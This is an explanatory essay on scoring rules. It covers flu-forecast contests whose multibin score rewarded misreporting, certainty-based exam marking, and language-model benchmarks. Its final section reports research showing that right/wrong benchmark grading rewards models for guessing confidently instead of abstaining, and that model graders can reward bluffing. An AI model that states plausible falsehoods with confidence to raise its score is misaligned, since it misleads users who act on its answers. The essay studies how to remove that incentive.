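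CDC changed the window over time. In 2015/16, it counted the correct bin and one bin on each side for every quantity (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019, *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*). Bins for illness levels were then 0.5 points wide, so the window covered 1.5 points. When CDC narrowed these bins to 0.1 points, it counted five on each side, for a window of 1.1 points. For timing, it kept one week on each side.

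CDC designed the score with the contest's participants. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* that the window was meant to cover errors too small to much affect policymakers' decisions. Nicholas Reich and colleagues, in a study of the contests quoted in Bracher's *On the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* (2019), describe the aim as "accuracy of practical significance". The window also made scores less sensitive to revisions, because late reports from clinics can move a week's illness figure by a bin or two after its first release.

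### Why the window rewards narrower forecasts

Bracher pointed out in a letter that the multibin log score is not proper. He proved it in a longer companion piece, *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019).

Take any forecast and blur it, by replacing the probability in each bin with the average over that bin and its d neighbours on each side. The total probability in a window is then 2d + 1 times the blurred probability of the bin at its centre. Taking logarithms gives

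multibin log score = log score of the blurred forecast + ln(2d + 1).

(The proof assumes that the forecaster gives no probability to the d bins at either end of the list, so that the blurred probabilities still add up to 1. Adding empty bins at the ends guarantees this.)

The last term is the same for every forecast, so it doesn't affect what a team should submit. The team is in effect scored by the ordinary log score of its blurred forecast. That score is strictly proper, so the best blurred forecast equals the team's belief. If the team submits its belief, the blurred forecast is too wide, so it does better to submit a narrower forecast that blurring turns into its belief. If no such forecast exists, the team can search numerically for the one whose blurred version comes closest.

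The overlap between windows causes the problem. If the CDC had divided the season into fixed three-week blocks and scored the total probability in the correct block, an honest forecast would have been among the best, as with a proper score for rain ranges. But a forecast that missed by one week and fell in the next block would have got no credit. A moving window gives that credit by counting each week's probability towards three different outcomes. A forecaster can exploit this by putting probability on weeks that count towards the most likely outcomes.

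In Bracher's simplest example, a forecaster is sure that the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks the three equally likely, so an honest forecast puts a probability of one third on each. If the peak comes in week 4, the window contains all the probability and the score is 0. If it comes in week 3 or 5, the window contains two thirds and the score is ln(2/3) = −0.405. The expected score is −0.270. Week 4 is inside the window in all three cases, so a forecaster who falsely claims to be certain of week 4 scores 0 in each, which is never worse than the honest forecast's score.

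With a slightly wider belief, the best submission can have two peaks. If the forecaster believes the probability is 1/3 for week 4 and 1/6 for each of weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6, the best submission puts 1/2 on each of weeks 3 and 5 and nothing on week 4.

| Peak week | Belief | Best report | Probability in the window, honest report | Probability in the window, best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
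| 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The expected score rises from −0.637 to −0.462. The forecaster gives zero probability to week 4, the week they think most likely, but this does not lower their score, because the probabilities on weeks 3 and 5 both count if the peak falls in week 4.

When a forecaster's belief is lopsided, the best report can leave out the week they consider most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster gives week 2 a 60% chance and weeks 3 to 6 chances of 20%, 12.5%, 5% and 2.5%. The best report puts about 91% on week 3 and 9% on week 5, which raises the expected score from −0.417 for reporting the true belief to −0.256. Moving probability from week 2 to week 3 helps because it still counts if the peak comes in week 2 and also counts if the peak comes in week 4.

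### Rescoring the Los Alamos forecasts

Bracher then measured how this strategy would have scored in a real contest, using the public 2016/17 national forecasts from the Los Alamos National Laboratory team, which had done very well over several seasons. Bracher treated each forecast as the team's true belief, computed the report with the highest expected score under that belief, and scored both the original and the optimized forecasts against what happened.

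| Quantity | Average score, submitted forecasts | Average score, optimized forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Illness one week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Illness two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Illness three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Illness four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Onset week | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Peak height | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The optimized forecasts scored better on all seven quantities. The exponential of an average score gives the typical probability that the forecasts assigned to the window. Optimization raised this probability from 0.74 to 0.83 for the one-week-ahead forecasts and from 0.68 to 0.72 for the onset forecasts.

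These gains were not guaranteed, since the strategy improves the score that the forecaster expects, and the real outcomes could have made the actual score worse. The test covers one team in one season, and its results are not independent. For example, all the onset forecasts concern the same onset date. The test supports the proof by showing that the strategy can improve scores on real data, but it doesn't show how much other teams would gain.

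The optimized forecasts would have been poor guides for a health department. Those for illness one week ahead consisted of spikes, and the gaps between them ruled out levels that were likely under the original forecasts.

Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, but thought teams could do so by accident. Forecasters commonly adjust a model until it gets the best score on past seasons. If that score rewards narrow forecasts, the adjustment will make the model too confident, even if nobody on the team knows why.

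Brooks and colleagues, whose system CDC ranked as the most accurate in 2015/16, combined several models and chose their weights by testing the combinations on past seasons. Weights chosen to maximize the multibin score would have favoured the narrower models. The team instead chose the weights using the ordinary log score, partly because it is proper, although CDC judged that season's contest only by the multibin score.

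### The reply and the change of rule

Reich and colleagues answered Bracher's letter in the same journal, PNAS, and agreed that the score was not proper. They explained that CDC had chosen the moving window to reward forecasts that put substantial probability close to the observed value.

The tolerance window makes forecast accuracy easier to explain. A health official can understand "the team typically put 74% of its probability within half a point of the right answer" without knowing what a log score is. If teams submit honest forecasts regardless of how they are scored, this is a fair summary of how useful the forecasts were.

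The window still gives forecasters a reason to misreport, even if officials care only about the probability of being close. In the two-peak example, the forecaster believes there is a two-thirds chance that the peak will come in weeks 3 to 5, but gets the best expected score by reporting that it is certain to. An official who read only the three-week total would therefore be misled. Bracher suggested evaluating forecasts with a proper score, such as the ordinary log score, and publishing measures that are easier to read alongside it. This removes the incentive to misreport, provided that teams care only about the proper score.

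Starting with the 2019/20 season, CDC dropped the window and counted only the probability in the correct bin. In *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*, Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021) attribute the change to Bracher's letter and the reply. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* gives the same starting season.

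The change made scores sensitive to revisions again. Suppose a team puts 0.30 on one bin and 0.05 on the next. If a late report moves the official figure from the first bin to the second, the team's score falls from −1.20 to −3.00. But teams knew that CDC would score forecasts against the figures available in week 28, well after the season. They could allow for revisions by widening their forecasts, as Brooks and colleagues did by modelling how past figures had changed. The ordinary log score rewards that work, some of which is unnecessary under the window.

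The new rule was not perfectly proper either, because CDC kept the minimum score of −10. A forecast that gives the observed bin zero probability gets the same score as one that gives it 0.000045, whose logarithm is −10. Forecasters can therefore raise their expected score by assigning zero to any bin they believe has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance and spreading that probability over the others. The expected gain is less than 0.0001 per bin, so this flaw matters far less than the window did.

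### Intervals for hospital admissions

When FluSight resumed in 2021/22 after a season's gap, it asked for forecasts of hospital admissions, and CDC replaced the single-bin score with the weighted interval score. Bracher and Reich had by then written a guide to this score with Evan Ray and Tilmann Gneiting, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021). COVID-19 forecasters were already reporting intervals instead of full lists of probabilities, and the log score cannot be computed from intervals alone.

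Suppose a team gives an 80% interval for the number of admissions, with a 10% chance that the number falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above. The interval score is the interval's width plus, if the number falls outside, ten times its distance from the nearer end. Lower scores are better. An interval from 2,000 to 3,000 scores 1,000 if there are 2,900 admissions and 3,000 if there are 3,200.

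With a factor of ten, a team gets its best expected score by reporting the interval it believes. Raising the upper end by one admission always adds 1 to the score, but subtracts 10 if the outcome is above the original end. This lowers the expected score only while the team believes the chance of a higher outcome is more than 10%, so it should stop where that chance is exactly 10%. The same argument determines the lower end. For an interval with probability 1 − α, the factor is 2/α.

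The weighted interval score combines several such intervals with the forecast's median. It adds up the interval scores, each multiplied by its α/2, then adds half the distance between the median and the outcome, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus one half. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because different beliefs with the same median and interval endpoints lead to the same report.

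This score also gives credit for near misses, which was the purpose of the window. It approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. The version for weeks takes the forecast probability that the peak will have come by each week and adds up the Brier scores of those probabilities. In Bracher's first example, an honest forecast of one third on each week has an expected penalty of 2/9 for week 3 and 2/9 for week 4, a total of 0.44. A forecast that is certain of week 4 has an expected penalty of 1/3 for each, a total of 0.67, so the honest forecast now scores better. The certain forecast is penalized 1 if the peak comes in week 5 and 4 if it comes in week 8. CDC could therefore have rewarded closeness without a window, although the score could no longer be read simply as a probability of being close enough.

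CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, which analysed 28 models, reports each model's weighted interval score as a ratio to that of a baseline that carries the current number of admissions forward. A ratio below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. The baseline's score is lower when admissions stay flat than when they jump, so dividing by it makes an error count for more in a quiet period. This gives a team a slight reason to shift its forecasts towards no change. Averaging over a whole season before dividing should remove most of this incentive.

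Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) review ten seasons between 2014/15 and 2024/25 in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. They score the six seasons of illness forecasts with the exponential of the log score, and the four seasons of hospital forecasts with a log-transformed relative weighted interval score. No type of model was consistently best, but CDC's combined forecast was among the top performers every year.

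Hines and colleagues also found that teams with more years in the contest tended to be more accurate, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Experience could teach a team to forecast better or to fit its model to the scoring rule, and the correlation doesn't show which. The distinction matters less under a proper score, because the reports that score best on average are also those that best match what happens.

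The money a forecast saves its user is a more direct measure of practical significance. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) estimates these savings for FluSight forecasts of peak height. The decision is like Alice's about the umbrella, except that the threshold for taking precautions is the ratio of their cost to the loss from a severe peak. The study compares the decision-maker's expected expense using a model's forecast with that using historical frequencies. Most models saved money for some range of cost-loss ratios, so whether a forecast was accurate enough to be useful depended on the decision.

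## Exams marked by stated certainty

Examiners can also collect probabilities in coarse form, by asking students how sure they are of each answer. The physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin introduced one such scheme, certainty-based marking, at University College London in 1994. Students give each answer a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks to match its level, and a wrong one earns 0, −2 or −6. A blank earns 0.

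Gardner-Medwin explains in *Confidence-Based Marking* that strong students can often get most answers right from superficial associations, so ordinary marking gives them little reason to check their thinking. The certainty levels have numbers instead of names because phrases such as "very sure" mean different things to different people.

### Where one level overtakes the next

Let p be the student's probability that their answer is right. The expected marks are

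- level 1: p
- level 2: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- level 3: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6.

Plotted against p, the expected marks form three straight lines, each steeper than the one before. The line for level 1 rises from 0 to 1. The line for level 2 starts at −2, crosses zero at p = 1/2 and ends at 2. The line for level 3 starts at −6, crosses zero at p = 2/3 and ends at 3. Level 2 overtakes level 1 at p = 2/3, where 4p − 2 = p, and level 3 overtakes level 2 at p = 4/5, where 9p − 6 = 4p − 2. A student who is 70% sure expects 0.7 marks from level 1, 0.8 from level 2 and 0.3 from level 3.

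A student exactly at a break-even point is indifferent between two levels, as a forecaster is at the edge between two rain ranges. Anywhere else, one level gives the student the best expected mark, but the marks don't distinguish between probabilities within that level. Someone who is 82% sure and someone who is 99% sure both claim level 3. On true/false questions, p is never below one half, since a student who thought an answer was probably wrong would choose the other one. The three levels therefore cover 50–67%, 67–80% and 80–100%. In *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (1995), Gardner-Medwin shows that the marks for such questions also roughly follow the log score, except that the lowest mark is −6 instead of minus infinity.

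A similar-looking mark scheme can fail to reward students for reporting their certainty honestly. Gardner-Medwin describes a rival scheme with penalties of −1, −2 and −3, which another paper had wrongly attributed to the UCL project. Its expected mark at level c is c(2p − 1), so level 3 is best whenever p is above one half, and leaving the question blank is best whenever p is below it. Students who followed advice to claim level 1 when unsure would score worse than students who always claimed level 3.

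Marks can also vary continuously with certainty. In *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, Karlsson and Lunander (2025) award x marks for a right answer given with stated certainty x. Honest reporting then maximises the expected mark only if a wrong answer earns x + ln(1 − x) plus a constant. This has no lower limit as x approaches 1, so they set the mark for a wrong answer given with 100% certainty to −5. They tried the scheme on 126 statistics students in a 20-question exam with a maximum of 20 marks, and estimated that one student lost about 42 marks through misjudged certainty. Three certainty levels record less about each belief, but they limit the worst penalty to twice the best mark, instead of five times.

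### Seventeen medical exams

By 2006, UCL had used the scheme in 17 first- and second-year medical exams, each with 250–300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) compared the resulting scores with the number of right answers. A reliable exam ranks students in much the same order whichever questions it contains. One way to test this is to split the questions into odd- and even-numbered halves and see how well scores on one half predict scores on the other.

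| Score on one half | Score on the other half | Correlation, whole class | Correlation, bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong | Right/wrong | 0.814 | 0.428 |
| Certainty-based | Certainty-based | 0.859 | 0.560 |
| Certainty-based | Right/wrong | 0.829 | 0.460 |

Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a set of questions ranks students, rose from 0.887 to 0.924. Some of the improvement probably comes from differences in how well students judge their own certainty, which would affect their marks in both halves. But certainty-based scores also predict the number of right answers slightly better than right/wrong scores do (last row of the table). Certainty-based marking gives a lucky guess a third of the credit of a well-founded answer if the student admits to guessing, whereas ordinary marking gives both the same credit.

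These results depend on students choosing levels sensibly, and on average they did. Gardner-Medwin's 1995 paper covers 107 anonymous practice sessions, in which students got 56% of their level 1 answers right, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure falls in the range where that level gives the highest expected mark. But the level 3 figure is close to the bottom of its range, which starts at 80%, so some level 3 answers must have had a lower chance than that of being right.

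In the exams, most students' percentages also fell in the right ranges. Where they didn't, Gardner-Medwin re-marked the answers at the level that suited the percentage, so that nobody could blame a fail on poor calibration alone. These corrections averaged 1.2%. They exceeded 2% for overconfidence on 3.1% of papers and for underconfidence on 18%, so students more often lost marks through caution. The correction also reduces the penalty for overclaiming. If 70% of a student's level 3 answers are right, they average 0.3 marks, and re-marking them at level 2 raises the average to 0.8.

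Students were less accurate with other kinds of question. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, in *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College*, report overconfidence in practice tests where students chose the best of several answers. Students may have lacked practice, or they may have been rightly sure that some options were wrong and carried that confidence over to their final choice.

### Objections from teachers and students

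Gardner-Medwin compared 190 women and 141 men at UCL and found no significant difference in the percentage of answers they got right at any certainty level, in coursework or in exams. This is evidence against the common criticism that the scheme favours bold students over diffident ones, and so men over women. In the 1995 practice data, men claimed level 3 for 58% of their answers and women for 31%, but the men also got more answers right, and the percentages right at each level were almost the same. The relation between certainty-based scores and percentages correct was also nearly identical across ethnic groups.

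Most of these students had practised the scheme, and Gardner-Medwin accepts that groups might differ when they first meet it. Karlsson and Lunander's students had only a 15-minute introduction, and the women overestimated their chances more than the men did at high levels of stated confidence. The women also scored lower, which may account for the difference.

Attitudes to risk affect the levels students choose. Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, modelled the answers of 334 physiotherapy students in six exams. The students claimed too little certainty when they were likely to be right and too much when they were likely to be wrong. UCL students were also more cautious about claiming level 3 in exams than in coursework. Caution loses a student few marks near a break-even point. A student who is 82% sure loses 0.1 marks on average by claiming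 level 2 instead of level 3, while one who is 90% sure loses 0.5.

Ordinary negative marking, with one fixed penalty for every wrong answer, also disadvantages cautious students, because they leave more questions blank. *Hit or Miss?* (Akyol, Key and Krishna, 2022) found that women and high-ability students were more risk averse in the Turkish university entrance exam, though the effect on scores was small. Certainty-based marking gives students no reason to leave a blank, because a level 1 answer can't lose marks.

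A third complaint is complexity. Some UCL students found the principles complicated at first but had no trouble after practice. *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022) reports a trial of the scheme in a voluntary revision exam at the University of Ljubljana. In the trial, 78% of students thought it fair and 94% useful, although 40 of the 89 participants did not complete the questionnaires. Several students expected it to make graded exams more stressful, and some disliked the idea that a student with fewer right answers could get a better grade. The educational benefit is also uncertain. *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019) found that using the scheme for practice made students like the course more but did not raise their final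 exam scores.

The marks can also look discouraging, since a student with 80% of answers right typically gets only half the maximum. Gardner-Medwin (2013), in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, proposes adding a bonus to the percentage of right answers instead. The bonus is one tenth of the difference between the student's average mark and the average they would have got by claiming one suitable level throughout. *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide from the online learning platform Moodle, gives the example of a student with 80% right and an average mark of 1.5. Claiming level 3 throughout would have averaged 1.2, so the bonus is 0.03, which raises the score from 80% to 83%.

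This conversion keeps the scheme proper because it only rescales the certainty marks and adds an amount that depends on how many answers were right. In the UCL data, the new score improved reliability as much as adding 57% more questions to a right/wrong exam would have.

### A pass mark over the total

Stating certainty honestly maximizes a student's expected total, but a student who needs to pass cares about the chance of reaching the pass mark. Suppose one question remains and the student is 70% sure of the answer. The table gives the chance of passing at each certainty level.

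| Position before the last question | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 3 more marks | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Needs 2 more marks | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Needs 1 more mark | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| On the pass mark, or 1 mark above it | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 to 5 marks above it | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 6 or more marks above it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *Expected mark on the question* | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

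The student's honest level is 2. If they need three more marks to pass, they should claim level 3, because no other level can produce a pass. If they need only one, they can claim level 1 without reducing their chance of passing. If they have already reached the pass mark, they should claim level 1, and should do so even if they were 99% sure of their answer. The best level depends on the marks needed, so the examiner can no longer infer the student's certainty from the level they claim.

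UCL students filled in cards that a machine marked afterwards, so they couldn't track their totals as they went. A pass mark can still reward misreporting by students who know only roughly how well prepared they are. Suppose a quiz has 20 true/false questions, the pass mark is 15, and a student is 60% sure of every answer. If the student honestly claims level 1 throughout, passing takes at least 15 right answers, which happens 12.6% of the time. Claiming level 2 throughout makes the total four times the number of right answers, minus 40, so at least 14 right answers are needed. This raises the chance of passing to 25.0%, although the expected total falls from 12 marks to 8.

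Longer exams weaken this incentive. If a student is 70% sure of each of 250 answers and claims level 2 for nearly all of them, luck gives their total a standard deviation of about 29 marks, while the choice of level on one question changes it by only a few. If the student expects to finish on the pass mark, each extra mark adds almost the same amount to the chance of passing, so the break-even points hardly move. The certainty at which level 3 becomes worthwhile falls from 80% to 76% if the student expects to finish 29 marks below the pass mark, and rises to 83% if they expect to finish 29 marks above it.

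For students much further from the pass mark, the break-even points shift more, but the result is almost certain whatever they claim. With 250 questions and a pass mark of 188, the student who is 60% sure of every answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing with honest claims. Claiming level 2 throughout raises that chance to only about 0.3%.

Whether students respond to pass marks in this way is unclear. Karlsson and Lunander suggest that a student with little knowledge might overstate their certainty to improve the chance of passing, but leave the size of the effect to future research. They note that Wu and colleagues' exams had a cutoff and their own did not, which might explain why only Wu and colleagues found too much certainty on answers that were likely to be wrong. The comparison is weak because Karlsson and Lunander's students faced four cutoffs based on rank, with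 five bonus points for the top fifth of the class, four for the next fifth and so on.

In REAP's *Chat Transcript for Session Topic* (2007), Gardner-Medwin said that the only mismatch between certainty and accuracy at UCL was among very weak students, who tended to be overconfident. These students may have misjudged their own knowledge or gambled on a pass, and the percentages correct at each certainty level can't distinguish the two.

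Right/wrong marking without penalties avoids the problem because giving the most likely answer to every question maximizes both the expected score and the chance of passing. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, recommend it partly because it works whatever the student is trying to achieve. An examiner could decide who passes by counting right answers, and use certainty-based marks only for feedback. But this would give up the extra reliability of certainty-based marks, which was largest among the bottom third of the class, where most decisions about passing are made.

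## Benchmarks that grade language models right or wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing language models. Most benchmarks award 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The model's accuracy is its average score. Grading answers only as right or wrong can do more harm here than in a student's exam, because people act on a model's answers but not on a student's.

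Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this grading helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. In their account, hallucinations first arise because a model that learns to predict text cannot work out one-off facts, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but abstaining lowers its accuracy.

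### Why guessing beats abstaining

Let p be the model's probability that its best answer is right. Answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better unless p is exactly zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that if one of a finite number of possible responses must be correct, some response always beats abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns. This is because at least one response must have a positive probability of being correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and "I don't know" always scores 0.

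The confidence threshold, the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, is therefore 0. A model does best by answering whether its confidence is 1% or 99%, and the score does not reward it for reporting which.

Two OpenAI models show this effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran each model twice, first with the questions alone and then with an instruction to make a best guess when unsure.

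| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only a tenth of a point per error would reverse the ranking. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so abstaining explains its lower accuracy on the plain questions. The instruction led it to answer about another 62% of the question set, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got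 wrong.

### How ten popular benchmarks grade

Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards are graded. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests without that option. In SWE-bench, a model writes a software patch that either passes the tests or fails. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, also measures how well models' confidence matches how often they are right, but its main score is accuracy.

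The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets a 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score below a hallucination. Language models used as graders also sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which can reward bluffing.

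The survey covers the benchmarks that get the most attention, and some others give credit for uncertainty. HELM, the evaluation project behind one of the four leaderboards, also runs a safety leaderboard that includes a test of social bias. Many of that test's questions describe a situation without enough information to identify a culprit, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests cannot outweigh the many that penalize abstaining.

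This argument depends on developers choosing data, training methods and models largely by their benchmark scores. The survey shows what the scores reward but not how strongly developers respond. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so a small loss of accuracy on one benchmark evidently doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model. The incentive is more likely to matter when a developer compares averages over many benchmarks, all of which count abstentions as failures.

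### Stating the penalty in the question

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model with probability p of being right expects

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

from answering. This is positive when p is above L/(1 + L), so the confidence threshold is t = L/(1 + L).

A benchmark can create the same threshold by rewarding abstentions. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The penalty L is therefore t/(1 − t).

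| Penalty for a wrong answer, L | Confidence threshold, t |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 |

(An earlier version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would give a threshold of two thirds.)

The main proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer, or the credit for abstaining, in the question itself. Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric, and a question that doesn't mention the scoring has a closed rubric. No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for a lift's maximum load could be dangerous. A hidden penalty favours cautious models if it is large and bold ones if it is small. When the penalty is stated, the same model can do well in either case by changing how often it abstains.

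"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, and not only new hallucination tests, state the penalty L for a wrong answer in their instructions. Developers already compete on the established benchmarks, and a version with L = 0 would still measure ordinary accuracy.

### Four models and a consistency check

To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues checked whether a simple method for reducing hallucinations would look worthwhile under each kind of scoring. The model answers a question twice, independently, then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. They tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

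The table gives average scores, and higher is better. Closed-rubric scores with L = 1 include the penalty, although the model was not told about it when answering.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with the check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with the check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
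| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with the check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with the check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut this share from 44% to 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. A developer would reject the method if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it if they counted each error as −1.

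In the two open-rubric columns, the check improves every score. But the second column shows that the check helps under a penalty even if the question doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also helps separately, because models adjust to it without any check. With L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated the scoring, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

The gains with an open rubric and L = 0 are less informative. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so in that condition the model instead picked the better of its two answers, and the gain of 0.01 or 0.02 comes from the second attempt. A developer who reports only the L = 0 score still has no reason to teach a model to abstain, so the proposal depends on leaderboards also publishing scores with larger penalties.

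With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than the 0 they would have scored by abstaining on every question. A negative score with L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

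SimpleQA may exaggerate this overconfidence. According to *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI required most of the questions to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. If models tend to be confidently wrong about the same things, they will make more confident errors on questions chosen this way than on ordinary ones.

### Objections to open rubrics

People who use language models rarely state how sure they want an answer to be. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are more realistic for this reason, and that they could also be used to test whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be. A model could adjust perfectly to stated penalties and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. GPT-5-mini's habit of abstaining without being asked helps users, but an open rubric with L = 0 gives no credit for it.

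A single model can learn to respond to different thresholds, though imperfectly. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, describe an earlier attempt at training in which the hallucination rate hardly changed with the stated threshold, and another group's argument that one model lacks the capacity to follow every threshold. They trained a small model that does respond, using rewards based on the same penalties. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

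The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out many of the ways people express uncertainty. A response might be "probably 1912", a decade instead of a year, or a question about what the user means. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than a false choice between right and wrong. For long answers such as biographies, they suggest that a benchmark would also need to count the errors in each answer.

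### What one threshold leaves out

With a penalty for wrong answers, a model's decision to answer shows only whether its confidence is above a single threshold, t. If t = 0.75, a model answers at both 76% and 99% confidence, and abstains at both 10% and 74%. This is the single-threshold test from the discussion of rain forecasts.

Asking the same question with several thresholds narrows the range. If a model answers at 0.5 and 0.75 but abstains at 0.9, its choices imply a belief between 0.75 and 0.9. Adding up its scores gives a proper score for ranges of probability. Let X be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that answers at threshold t scores

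(X − t)/(1 − t),

which is 1 for a right answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. This has the form that Mitchell and Ferro derived for moving past an edge at t, with a weight of 1/(1 − t). The weights for thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 are 2, 4 and 10, so the highest threshold counts most.

If the benchmark instead gives credit for abstaining, answering changes the score by X − t, and every threshold has a weight of 1. The two versions create the same incentive at each threshold, but they can rank imperfect models differently once the scores are averaged. Suppose a model answers every question regardless of the stated threshold and is right 70% of the time. With penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, it scores 0.7, 0.4, −0.2 and −2.0, an average of −0.275, and loses to a model that always abstains and scores 0. With credit for abstaining, it scores 0.7 at every threshold and beats the model that always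 abstains, whose average is about 0.54. Anyone who combines several thresholds into one leaderboard score therefore has to decide how much each threshold matters.

### Benchmarks that already penalize errors

The best-known current example is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and higher is better. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so L = 1 and the confidence threshold is 0.5.

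The instructions disclose only part of the rubric. They tell the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they don't give the penalty for an error. A model that took "confident" to mean 80% sure would lose points by abstaining on questions where it was 60% sure.

Partly correct answers score 0, the same as abstentions. For example, the correct answer to a question about the energy content of a fuel, to one decimal place, is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partly correct and scores 0, while 28.0 is wrong and scores −1. A model with high confidence in the whole number but not in the decimal can round its answer without risking a penalty, but the rounded answer scores no more than an abstention.

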